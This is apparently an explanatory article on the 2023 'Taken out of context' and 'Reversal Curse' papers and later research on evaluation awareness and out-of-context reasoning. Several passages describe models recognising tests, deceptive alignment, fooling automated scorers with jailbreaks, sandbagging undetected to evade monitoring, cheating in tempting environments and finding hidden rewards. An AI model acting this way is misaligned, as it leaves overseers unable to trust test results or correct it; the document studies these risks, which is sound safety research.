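# Owain Evans's group on situational awareness and the Reversal Curse, September 2023

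## What situational awareness means and why the group studied it

In September 2023 a team led by Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher then at the University of Oxford, released two papers on what large language models can infer from their training data. A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text how to continue a passage. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), released on 1 September, reported that a model can sometimes act on a description it met only in training. For example, GPT-3 read in training that an invented chatbot answers in German and, with certain prompts, replied in German when playing that chatbot. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), released on 21 September, reported that a model trained on "A is B" does not become any more likely to produce A when given B.

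Eight people wrote the first paper, *Taken out of context*: Lukas Berglund (Vanderbilt University), Asa Cooper Stickland (New York University), Mikita Balesni (Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour), Max Kaufmann (the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce), Meg Tong (independent), Tomasz Korbak (University of Sussex), Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Evans. Evans managed the project and did most of the writing, and Kokotajlo co-managed its first half. Everyone except Kokotajlo also co-wrote the second paper. They were a project team, not yet an institute, and were supported by SERI MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research under experienced mentors. Balesni and Stickland came across the Reversal Curse, the subject of the second paper, while working on the first, which mentions it among the open problems at the end.

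The team experimented on base models, which are language models that have learned only to predict text and have not been trained to follow instructions. These included several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1. The models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each word-piece only from those before it. To give a model new facts, the team finetuned it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Chatbot companies also finetune their models, first on example dialogues and then by rewarding answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

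### Three conditions

Situational awareness is the subject of the first paper alone. The term was already in use among people who worried about losing control of advanced AI, but it was loose, and Berglund and colleagues wanted something they could measure. On their definition a model M is situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

1. M knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like M, about as well as a human machine-learning engineer does.
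2. M can recognise which of these stages it is in now, wherever the stages differ enough to make that possible.
3. This knowledge is self-locating: M knows that the facts are facts about itself.

The team uses an example from philosophy to show why the third condition is needed. Brad Pitt wakes up with severe amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he won't act on it until it occurs to him that he might be Pitt. Similarly, a language model might have thorough knowledge of how developers test language models, and even of which answers score well, but make no use of it because nothing connects that knowledge with what the model is doing.

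An appendix restates the definition in terms of behaviour. A model "knows" a proposition if it answers "Yes" to every wording of the question whether the proposition is true. For the second condition, the model must know, for any input from its training or test data, whether the input came from training. The third condition uses a reward function R(y|x), which scores each output y to an input x:

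knows(argmax_y R(y|x) = ŷ) ⇒ M(x) = ŷ

In words, if the model knows that ŷ is the highest-scoring output, it outputs ŷ. The team does not claim much for this formula, and it has an odd consequence. If a model recognises a test, works out which answer would score best, and gives a different answer because it is the honest one, the formula, read literally, counts that model as unaware. The formula makes a disposition to chase reward part of situational awareness, which the informal definition treats as knowledge.

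Some later researchers have separated awareness from action. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measure only whether models can tell tests from real use, not whether they raise the question unprompted or act on the answer. Evans's definition in a later interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, still includes action. It covers a model's knowledge of its own identity, its awareness of its immediate environment, and its ability to use both to act rationally. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), another successor, describes five levels, starting with a system identifying itself as an AI. Telling a test from deployment is only the second level. The paper places the start of serious danger at the fourth, where a system reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future.

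Berglund and colleagues judged that base models at GPT-3's level had weak situational awareness at best and failed the second and third conditions of the 2023 definition. They expected this to change but were unsure at which stage of training. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, exposes it to papers and code about language models, but rewards it for predicting human documents, not for describing itself accurately. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does reward accurate self-description, but it makes up a very small part of training. ChatGPT with GPT-4 already seemed far more aware than any base model. The team thought that kind of awareness might be easier to control, and so less dangerous, than awareness that emerged unintentionally in pretraining.

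The paper offers an openly speculative explanation of why predicting text would teach a model what it is. One suggestion is that a model could predict its training data slightly better by using documents about that data. For example, a document in the training set might explain that the curators removed any text whose first 2,000 word-pieces match those of another. A model that understood this could conclude that a text matching an earlier one for its first 1,999 word-pieces must differ at the next. The team also recognized a weakness in this idea. A model might learn such regularities from many examples long before it could use the document explaining them, and self-knowledge would then give it no advantage.

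### From awareness to misleading safety tests

Developers test a model for safety before they release it, and the tests are useful only if they predict how the model will behave afterwards. The team was concerned because training data contain academic papers, code and social-media posts describing how such tests work. A model under test may connect its prompt with those descriptions, even though the prompt never mentions them. It could then do well on a test it has never seen, without examples or practice. Engineers already know a cruder version of this problem, called contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data and the model repeats memorised answers. Here the training data contain documents about the test, and a model needs some understanding to use them.

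A model that knows it is being tested could exploit flaws in the test. If human raters score the answers, the model may write what persuades them instead of what is true. The paper also describes a hypothetical model that has read about jailbreaks (inputs that trick an AI system into breaking its rules) and invents one to fool the automated scorer of a safety test. Or the model could behave exactly as a safe model would during the test while planning to do something else after release, which safety researchers call deceptive alignment. In each case, the overseers see a pass and have no sign that the test has failed.

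Awareness alone is not enough for that conclusion. The model must also have goals that conflict with its developers' intentions and be able to plan over a long period, and the people in charge must underestimate how much it understands. Berglund and colleagues assume these conditions for the sake of argument and do not test them. Their experiments test an intermediate step in the argument, whether information about a task that a model read in training changes what it does when the prompt does not repeat that information.

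The group tests even this only on a small scale. The "safety tests" are simple language tasks such as answering in German, and the model is probably just predicting text, without reasoning about what happens after the test. One experiment adds a reward, to see whether a description the model read earlier leads it to a hidden way of scoring highly. The experiments could understate what real training would produce, because finetuning on a few thousand artificial documents may be a poor way to learn facts. They could also overstate it, because real descriptions of safety tests are rare in pretraining data and often incomplete or wrong. The chatbots are also invented, and a model can play a fictitious company's assistant without any idea of what it is itself, so the third condition, which the Brad Pitt example illustrates, remains untested.

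### Out-of-context reasoning

The experiments measure out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts learned in training that the prompt does not state, without written intermediate steps. A model reasons this way when a training document influences its response to a prompt, and the two are related in a way that one can see only by understanding both. For example, the document might be a paper that describes a labelled dataset but includes no examples from it, and the prompt might be an unlabelled item from that dataset. A model that uses facts from the paper to guess the label is reasoning out of context. The team admits that it leaves vague how much understanding the connection must require. They mean roughly a connection that a human expert would grasp and a simple measure of word similarity would miss. They also concede that nearly all reasoning by language models draws on training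 to some degree.

The paper makes the contrast concrete with one output, a reply in German about the weather, which a model can reach by three routes:

- **In-context reasoning.** The prompt itself contains the instruction to answer in German, and the model follows it.
- **Memorisation.** The prompt contains no instruction, but it exactly matches an example in the finetuning data, and the model reproduces the reply it saw there.
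- **Out-of-context reasoning.** The prompt asks how the assistant of a company called Latent AI would answer. One training document states that Latent AI makes Pangolin, and another that Pangolin answers in German. The model has to combine them and then actually write German, although the document about German has no keyword in common with the prompt.

The team credits the phrase "out-of-context" to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), who had found that models make more use of information from sources that proved accurate earlier in finetuning.

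The ban on written intermediate steps follows from the argument about safety tests. If a model could exploit a test only by writing out "this looks like the test in that paper", overseers could read the reasoning and stop it. The concern is therefore a model that can exploit the test without writing out its reasoning. Developers now rely heavily on reading models' written reasoning, but this check has become less secure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection.

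Berglund and colleagues studied out-of-context reasoning rather than situational awareness itself mostly because they wanted to forecast its emergence. Some abilities are absent in small models and appear abruptly in large ones, so a dangerous ability of that kind would arrive without warning. The team therefore looked for a component that situational awareness plausibly requires and that grows smoothly with model size, so that researchers could measure it in small models and extrapolate. A model that can't reason out of context at all is unlikely to become situationally aware through pretraining, but the authors acknowledge that a model with a perfect score might still be harmless. They add that their small, uniform finetuning sets may understate what models can do, which makes a low score less reassuring.

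### What researchers have measured since

Evans and others soon tested awareness more directly. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on about 12,000 questions across some 17 tasks. One task gives an instruction for AIs and a different one for humans, and the model must follow the one that applies to it. This comes close to testing the third condition. Evans found that many models had surprising trouble with it. Base models generally did much worse than models trained with RLHF.

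Most work since then has been on the second condition, now called "evaluation awareness". Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were tests. According to Li and colleagues, the best result in that study was an AUROC of 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Li and colleagues' own study of 12 models found scores from 0.76 to 0.89, with the newest model highest in each of the three commercial families. These figures measure how well models can recognize tests when asked, and the style of whichever model wrote the real-use transcripts distorts them somewhat. On the older question of pretraining, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a signal inside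 the base versions of Olmo, an open model family, that distinguishes tests from other text and becomes stronger with finetuning. A model could have such a signal without knowing that it is the one being tested.

Models also bring the subject up unasked. Apollo Research reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in Apollo's tests for scheming. In September 2026, according to the trade outlet Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Transformer reported that Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests "substantial evidence" of alignment or misalignment. Anthropic examines its models' internals as well as their written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) cites the company's finding that in 43%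 of audit transcripts Claude Mythos 5.2 privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they recognize a test, as the 2023 argument suggests they would. OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar real work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use, yet they behaved worse in the test by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their behavior depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of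 the runs in which they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, and so presumably took the warnings for an attack. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately. Still, the results fit the 2023 argument better than they first appear to, because it applies to models that know how a test works, and many of these models knew only that they were being tested.

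A small experiment from November 2026 looks more like the feared case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. The prompt also stated outright that this was a test, so the model didn't need to infer it from anything it had read in training.

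## Acting on facts read only in training

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on something it has only read about by inventing seven chatbots, each with one task. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Kakapo picks the name out of a tweet, Narwhal judges whether a fragment of poetry is positive or negative, and Quokka answers every question with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The team finetuned base models on descriptions of these chatbots but not on examples of their replies. At test time, the prompt gave a chatbot's name and an input, such as "What's the weather like?", and the model had to write the chatbot's reply. Each chatbot had 100 test questions. Simple programs, such as a language detector for Pangolin, marked most of the replies.

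### Repetition and rewording

In Experiment 1a, each chatbot had a one-sentence description, which the team copied 300 times. They finetuned GPT-3-175B, the largest model, on the copies for up to five passes. It averaged at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before finetuning, and the team attributed the difference to noise in the marking of one task. The model scored higher after one pass than after five.

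In real training data, a fact usually appears in many wordings. The team imitated this in Experiment 1b by adding many rewordings of each fact to the training set, a method called paraphrase augmentation. They wrote five versions of each description and had ChatGPT expand them to 300, in styles as different as "The Pangolin AI replies in German" and "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked by hand that no rewording contained an example of the task. After one pass over these texts, GPT-3-175B scored 17%.

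The team also added demonstrations of other tasks, in the form of a description and 50 worked examples for each of three chatbots that were not part of the test. One of these, for example, answered in French. A model might learn from the demonstrations that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour, and apply that to Pangolin, for which it had only a description. With both paraphrases and demonstrations, GPT-3-175B reached 37%. With demonstrations but no paraphrases, it did no better than an untrained model, but replacing a tenth of the repeated copies with paraphrases was enough to beat that baseline.

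Accuracy differs widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives accuracy in percent with both paraphrases and demonstrations. The GPT-3 models are listed in order of size, and davinci is GPT-3-175B.

| Chatbot and task | ada | babbage | curie | davinci | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangolin: German | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Albatross: wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
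| Raccoon: antonyms | 0 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 51 | 31 |
| Aardvark: calling codes | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Kakapo: names | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Narwhal: sentiment | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Quokka: fixed phrase | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 76 | 98 |
| Average | 10 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 22 | 23 |

Pangolin, the paper's leading example, does badly here. With this prompt no GPT-3 model answered in German at all.

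The models had less trouble remembering the descriptions than acting on them. Given enough data, even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as possible when the team asked in new wordings what a chatbot does. They improved much less at doing what the descriptions said. Part of this is lack of skill, because small models also do worse when the instruction is in the prompt. But models of every size did worse when the instruction appeared only in training. The team also mixed ordinary web text into the finetuning set to make it more like real pretraining. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the set.

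### Combining two documents

Experiment 1c replaced the name in the prompt with an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant" or "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". As in the Latent AI example above, the model had to combine two training documents, which makes this a 2-hop test, whereas Experiments 1a and 1b are 1-hop. LLaMA-13B had the best average, 9%. Most scores were close to zero, but with one simple prompt format the GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German. The team argues that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German answers.

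The result suggests that the training texts about German affected the replies, but it is weaker evidence that the models followed the chain from Latent to Pangolin to German. The team tested Pangolin and Quokka on the same everyday user questions, so only the name or alias in the prompt distinguishes the two. In the 1-hop test, GPT-3-175B always gave Quokka's phrase when playing Quokka and never answered in German when playing Pangolin. In the 2-hop test, with the prompt format that produced German replies, the average score for all the other tasks, including Quokka's, was about zero. A model that answered everyday questions the same way regardless of the name would produce the same pattern.

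### Conflicting sources and a hidden reward

Real training data also contain false and outdated claims about AI systems. In Experiment 2 the team described 60 chatbots, and two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about what each one does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also stated, without naming a source, which description was right. GPT-3-175B then had to say what the other 20 do. It gave TechNews's description 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all 40 chatbots, 100% when TechNews had been right about 90% of them, and 92% when it had been right about 75%. When each source had been right half the time, the model chose TechNews in 60% of cases, which is close to chance. The models only had to recall the more reliable source's claim. Early runs in which they had to act on it were inconclusive.

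Experiment 3 asked whether a description could lead a model to a reward it would not otherwise find. The team used reinforcement learning, with a formula in place of human raters:

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where y is the reply, sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how positive it is, and is_german(y) is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. The prompts asked in English how Pangolin would review a certain film in one sentence. One version of LLaMA-7B had first read the same kind of descriptions as in Experiment 1b. For a control version, the team removed every description of Pangolin. They ran the reward training 50 times for each.

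The control version never found the bonus for German. It wrote increasingly positive reviews and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95. After 500 training steps, the version trained on text about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. The German bonus therefore contributed 0.88 × 10 = 8.8 points, or 96% of the total, and sentiment contributed about 0.36. That is far below the control's 0.95, but the German reviews may have been at least as favourable, because the program that scored sentiment was trained on IMDB film reviews, presumably in English. It gave only 0.33 to one German review that called the story fascinating and impressive.

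Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, and a model is unlikely to answer an English question in German. The Pangolin documents only had to make the model answer in German occasionally, so that the reward could strengthen that behaviour. This is an easier test than Experiment 1b, in which the model had to act on the description straight away. It is also the paper's cleanest evidence that descriptions change behaviour, because the two versions differed in less than 10% of their finetuning data. After the reward training, the model sometimes used German for other chatbots too. The main text suggests this is a general habit, but an appendix shows that the increase was about ten times smaller for one other chatbot than for Pangolin, and smaller still for another.

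### Objections from early readers

When the team posted the paper's introduction on AI safety forums, one reader suspected that the small models were doing little more than word association. The training texts put "Quokka" next to "helpful, harmless, and honest" hundreds of times, so a model could repeat the phrase without understanding that it describes a chatbot's behaviour. The team replied that they had repeated the experiment on different tasks that excluded Quokka's, and babbage still did better than ada, the smallest model. Their main results fit the reader's suspicion better. Without Quokka, the averages for ada and babbage fall to about 2%, the same as GPT-3-175B without training on these texts, while curie still scores 18% and davinci 25%.

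The same reader thought the results varied too much by task to support any neat explanation. The team replied that this is normal, and that other scaling curves look smooth because they average over many more tasks. They would have liked hundreds of tasks, but GPT-3's limited abilities made that hard. Their reply is a fair defence of the overall trend, but it helps less with the paper's purpose, which was to find something that grows smoothly enough to warn of a dangerous ability. The team hoped to avoid jumps like the one on Aardvark's calling codes, where accuracy is zero for ada and babbage and then 40% for curie.

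Another reader raised the limitation noted earlier, that a model can play a chatbot without any sense of self. The team agreed and said they had framed the paper around situational awareness because it was their reason for doing the work.

Nobody could say why paraphrases help. A reader asked whether variety itself matters or whether the 300 paraphrases happen to include a few especially useful ones. Team members guessed, but had not tested, that a small number of wordings, perhaps twenty, produce most of the benefit. They based this partly on Anthropic research that found that a small share of training documents accounts for much of the influence on a model's output.

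### Beyond invented chatbots

Later experiments tested the reverse, whether models can work out a description from examples. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scattered pieces of evidence in five tasks. One task used a hidden function such as 3x + 1. Evans explains in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that each training document held a single pair of numbers, too little to identify the function, and that the finetuned model then had to state the function in words. The models could do this without written reasoning, sometimes even when they failed with the same examples in the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Evans had informally asked alignment researchers beforehand whether it would work, and they had said no for most of the results.

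Models can also describe habits they acquired in training. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models finetuned on insecure code could report "The code I write is insecure". This comes closer to self-knowledge than playing Pangolin, because the statement is about the model's own behaviour. The same line of work found that narrow training can have broad effects. Models trained on insecure code became misaligned in unrelated areas, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

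Some of this may involve less reasoning than it seems to. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined models finetuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They found that in many published cases, finetuning had in effect added a constant steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity towards a general concept whatever the input. Training such a vector directly produced the same generalisation. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) extends the result to models that describe their own habits, where a single vector reproduced the finetuned behaviour in every setting tested. On this account, training pushes a model towards insecurity as a general theme, which also shows up when the model talks about itself. The model can therefore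 report writing insecure code without having reviewed its training examples and drawn a conclusion from them.

This explanation fits the chatbot experiments less easily. A constant push towards German would make a model speak German even when playing a different chatbot, such as Quokka, but the 2023 models had to keep seven tasks separate. However, most of the tasks had their own type of input, such as a country or an adjective, so a model could often have chosen the task from the input alone. Wang and colleagues also found that a constant vector was enough to produce backdoors, even though these seem to require a model to behave differently when the input contains a hidden trigger.

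In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, including Pangolin and Albatross. They then showed it a conversation in which it had apparently been replying in German, and asked for its name. It became more likely to answer "Pangolin". The equivalent test failed for Albatross and for Axolotl, a new chatbot that favours words beginning with a vowel. The smaller GPT-4o mini mostly failed. Models were better at describing the behaviour they had just seen than at naming the chatbot it belonged to.

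Combining facts from separate documents has proved harder for models than the German result suggested. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) call the earlier evidence, including their own team's, inconclusive. They finetuned four models on invented marriages and birthplaces, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they could usually say where Russ's spouse was born when allowed to write out the steps. Without written steps they did no better than chance, even though their training had included direct answers to such questions about 450 other couples.

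The models succeeded when both facts appeared together in one training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when one fact was invented and the other real. Llama 3 8B learned the favourite programming languages of invented people and was then asked questions such as who created a person's favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, it was right about 20% of the time. It could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it combined two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could recall both. The training used no paraphrases, only several passes over the data and a carefully chosen learning rate. So although paraphrases were necessary in the 2023 set-up, models can learn and use new facts without them.

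Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem is the linking name. A model learns to produce "Hay" when it learns who Russ's spouse is, but it learns to respond to "Hay" when it learns where Hay was born. Its internal preparation for writing the name may not help it look up the birthplace. Writing the name down avoids the problem because the model can then read it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly attributes the failure to a mismatch between layers, the successive stages of processing inside a model. The order in which the layers store the facts does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the models still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the first fact into earlier layers than the second. Their own hypothesis also does not explain why a mixture of real and invented facts works.

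Treating this weakness as a safeguard would be unwise. Balesni and colleagues note that a model may not need to connect obscure facts to cheat on a safety test, because the relevant information may be in the prompt or especially prominent in what it has learned. The evidence is also changing. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, still uses a 2-hop question as his first example: who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born? For further reading on such questions, he first recommends recent posts by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which he calls a notable update on past work.

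### Leaving alignment texts out of training

If models act on what they read in training, developers could control which texts they read. One forum reader proposed leaving texts about alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend) out of pretraining and keeping them as a separate, optional dataset, so that models would have no descriptions of safety tests to exploit. The reader also worried that gloomy predictions about AI might become self-fulfilling if models learned from them how an AI is supposed to behave. But the reader was torn, because an AI that helps people build more AI should know how hard alignment is.

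The team replied that such a filter might conflict with plans to have AI systems do alignment research. It would also miss some discussions of alignment, because some are disguised or allegorical. A developer might remove 99% or 99.9% of them but not all, and the team did not claim to know what effect that would have.

Their Experiment 3 tests a perfect filter on a small scale. With every description of Pangolin removed, the model never found the reward for German. A real filter would leave traces, and *Connecting the Dots* gives a reason to worry about them. In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans imagines developers removing dangerous information from thousands of documents but leaving the surrounding text. A model might infer the missing information by combining what remains.

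The insecure-code results suggest a different limit to filtering out texts about alignment. Those models became broadly misaligned after finetuning on code, without any new texts about alignment, so the filter would not have removed the finetuning data that caused the change. Filtering the pretraining data might still have made a difference, since the models had presumably read plenty about misbehaving AI there and may have drawn on it.

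Adding texts to the training data could also help. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words beginning with a vowel. A version already trained on texts about Axolotl picked up the habit more strongly than one that wasn't. If the same holds for more important traits, descriptions of an AI's behaviour could make that behaviour easier to train, whether it is good or bad.

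## The Reversal Curse experiments

In the first paper's chatbot experiments, some training texts put the chatbot's name before its description and others put it after. For the second paper, Berglund and colleagues kept the order fixed. They trained models on sentences that put a name before a description, then gave the models the description and asked for the name.

Their claim is about probabilities. Let n be a name and d the description that follows it in training. When the trained model meets d in a prompt, its probability for n is no higher than its probability for a random name n_r:

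P(n | d) ≤ P(n_r | d)

The claim is that the right name is no more likely an answer than other names, which is stronger than saying that the model answers wrongly. A model that answers wrongly could still have learned something if the right name had become more likely than other names.

The team also describes the result as a failure of logical deduction, but admits that this is a simplification. Language models predict what people would write, so a model might have inferred that "B is A" and still not write it. However, people often state the same fact in both orders. A model that had learned this pattern from its training data should assign "B is A" a higher probability after reading "A is B", whether or not it deduces anything.

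### Invented celebrities

For Experiment 1 of the Reversal Curse paper, the team used GPT-4 to make up celebrities and a description for each, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Each description was meant to fit only one person. The team randomly divided the facts into three subsets of 30. In one subset the name always came first, and in another the description did. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that facts in this dataset can be reversed.

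Every fact appeared in 30 wordings for each order used, making 3,600 documents. Each document was one short sentence, because a longer text about Barrington would probably repeat her name after mentioning the film and so contain both orders.

The team tested the finetuned models on ten new prompts for each fact in the two subsets that gave facts in only one order. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which GPT-3-175B gave exactly the right answer.

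| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

Zero accuracy doesn't show whether the model considered the correct name any more likely than a random one. During training, the model had seen many names follow descriptions, but never the names it now had to produce. It probably answered with one of the names it had seen in that position, which could hide a small increase in the correct name's probability. The team therefore compared log-probabilities, where a number closer to zero means a more likely name. In one run of GPT-3-175B, the correct name averaged −10.47 and a random name −10.28. In another, the correct name averaged −10.87 and a random name −11.15. The team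 trained four sizes of GPT-3 three times each and applied two statistical tests to each of the twelve runs, one comparing the averages and one comparing the whole distributions. None of the tests found a significant difference.

Each test used only 30 names, so it could have missed a modest effect. In one run, the random name was about 2.6 times as likely as the correct one, a gap of 0.97, yet the difference was not statistically significant. The random name was favoured in eleven of the twelve runs, including this one, so the averages give no hint of a small gain that the tests missed. The comparison may be biased, though, because the random names came from the finetuning set, and any from a subset where names follow descriptions would have had an unfair advantage.

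A smaller experiment avoids this problem by keeping the name the same and changing the description. The team used prompt tuning to train LLaMA-7B on 30 versions of the sentence about Daphne Barrington. This method leaves the model unchanged and trains artificial inputs that precede the prompt. Afterwards the model was no better at predicting her name from her own description than from other people's. The result held across ten runs, but the experiment tested only one fact.

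Berglund and colleagues tried to eliminate the effect by testing 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 model and 12 on LLaMA-7B, but reverse accuracy stayed near zero. They also enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 wordings of each fact. On facts written with the description first, the smallest GPT-3 model then scored 99.9% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse.

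The same models reversed facts almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt. After three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one direction. So the models can reverse a fact through in-context reasoning, but not when it has appeared only in their training data.

### Reversed instructions

Experiment 3 is closer to the chatbot work, because the model has to follow an instruction from its training data. Balesni and Stickland built the original version. It uses 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". The instructions in one training set give the question first ("Answer *question* with *answer*"), and those in the other give the answer first ("Answer with *answer* when you see *question*").

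For 1,000 of the pairs, the training set also included the question followed by its answer, to show the models how to follow the instruction. The team trained three sizes of LLaMA-1 for 20 passes over the data, with five runs per size, and tested them on the remaining pairs, for which the training set included only the instruction. All the models scored above 80% when the instructions put the question first and below 7% when they put the answer first.

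Berglund and colleagues attribute those few correct answers to chance. The answers are related to their questions, so a model that gives a fitting answer from its training data will sometimes be right. Longer training didn't help either, and accuracy fluctuated between 0% and 7%.

### GPT-4 and the parents of celebrities

In Experiment 2, the team tested existing models on facts about real people, without any finetuning. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for each one's mother and father. GPT-4 named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. The team then gave it each parent's name and asked it ten times to name a child. It named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs, and in 28% of all tries.

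The paper's abstract compares GPT-4's 79% accuracy in the forward direction, measured on all the parents, with its 33% accuracy in the reverse direction, measured only on the parents it had already named. On those 1,573 pairs, its forward accuracy is 100% by construction.

The team calls this evidence tentative, mainly because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. They suspect that more texts name the celebrity first than the parent first, but they couldn't check. They also found that the score seemed to depend on the wording of the prompt. A reader on LessWrong, where Berglund, Tong and colleagues had posted the paper's introduction, pointed out that the question that names the parent is harder regardless of order, because an obscure name may belong to many people while a famous name points to one. Experiment 1 doesn't have this problem, since all its celebrities are equally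 unknown and the models failed to reverse facts in both directions.

The paper's best-known example is a poor one. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son. Ryan Greenblatt objected that people refer to Cruise's mother by different names, though he thought most of the other examples worked. One of the team agreed that the example was badly chosen and said they hadn't known about the problem when they published. Berglund and colleagues still kept it in the abstract when they published the paper at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The example barely affects the average over 1,573 pairs.

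GPT-4 can also sometimes get this example right. One reader told it to list celebrities and their mothers if it didn't know the answer, and to see whether the answer turned up. This usually worked. Berglund and colleagues added a note to their post saying that other prompts can help, and predicted that GPT-4 would fail more reliably on less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

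The listing trick is consistent with the Reversal Curse because it has the model recall facts in the direction it already knows, from celebrity to mother, and write them down. Once "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" appears next to "Tom Cruise" in the text, the model only has to reverse a fact in its context, which even the smallest GPT-3 could do. The trick does show that a model can fail the direct question and still be able to retrieve the answer. It also depends on guessing the right sort of person to list, which is presumably why obscure celebrities are harder.

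GPT-4 may also have learned the answers but withheld them. OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, and most parents of celebrities are private individuals. To check this, the team tested base models from the LLaMA-1 family, which have had no such training. All of them were much better at identifying the parent than the child. Privacy training is therefore unlikely to have created the asymmetry, but this test doesn't show how many of GPT-4's failures were refusals. The objection doesn't apply to the finetuning experiments, because they used base models and invented facts.

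### Objections to the finetuning results

Several readers complained that "A is B" doesn't imply "B is A" in ordinary English. For example, "the apple is red" doesn't mean that red is the apple. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the same point in its more careful definition, which counts a test as valid only if the reversed question asks for the true inverse of the relation the model learned. Experiment 1 meets that standard, because if Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", then the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne.

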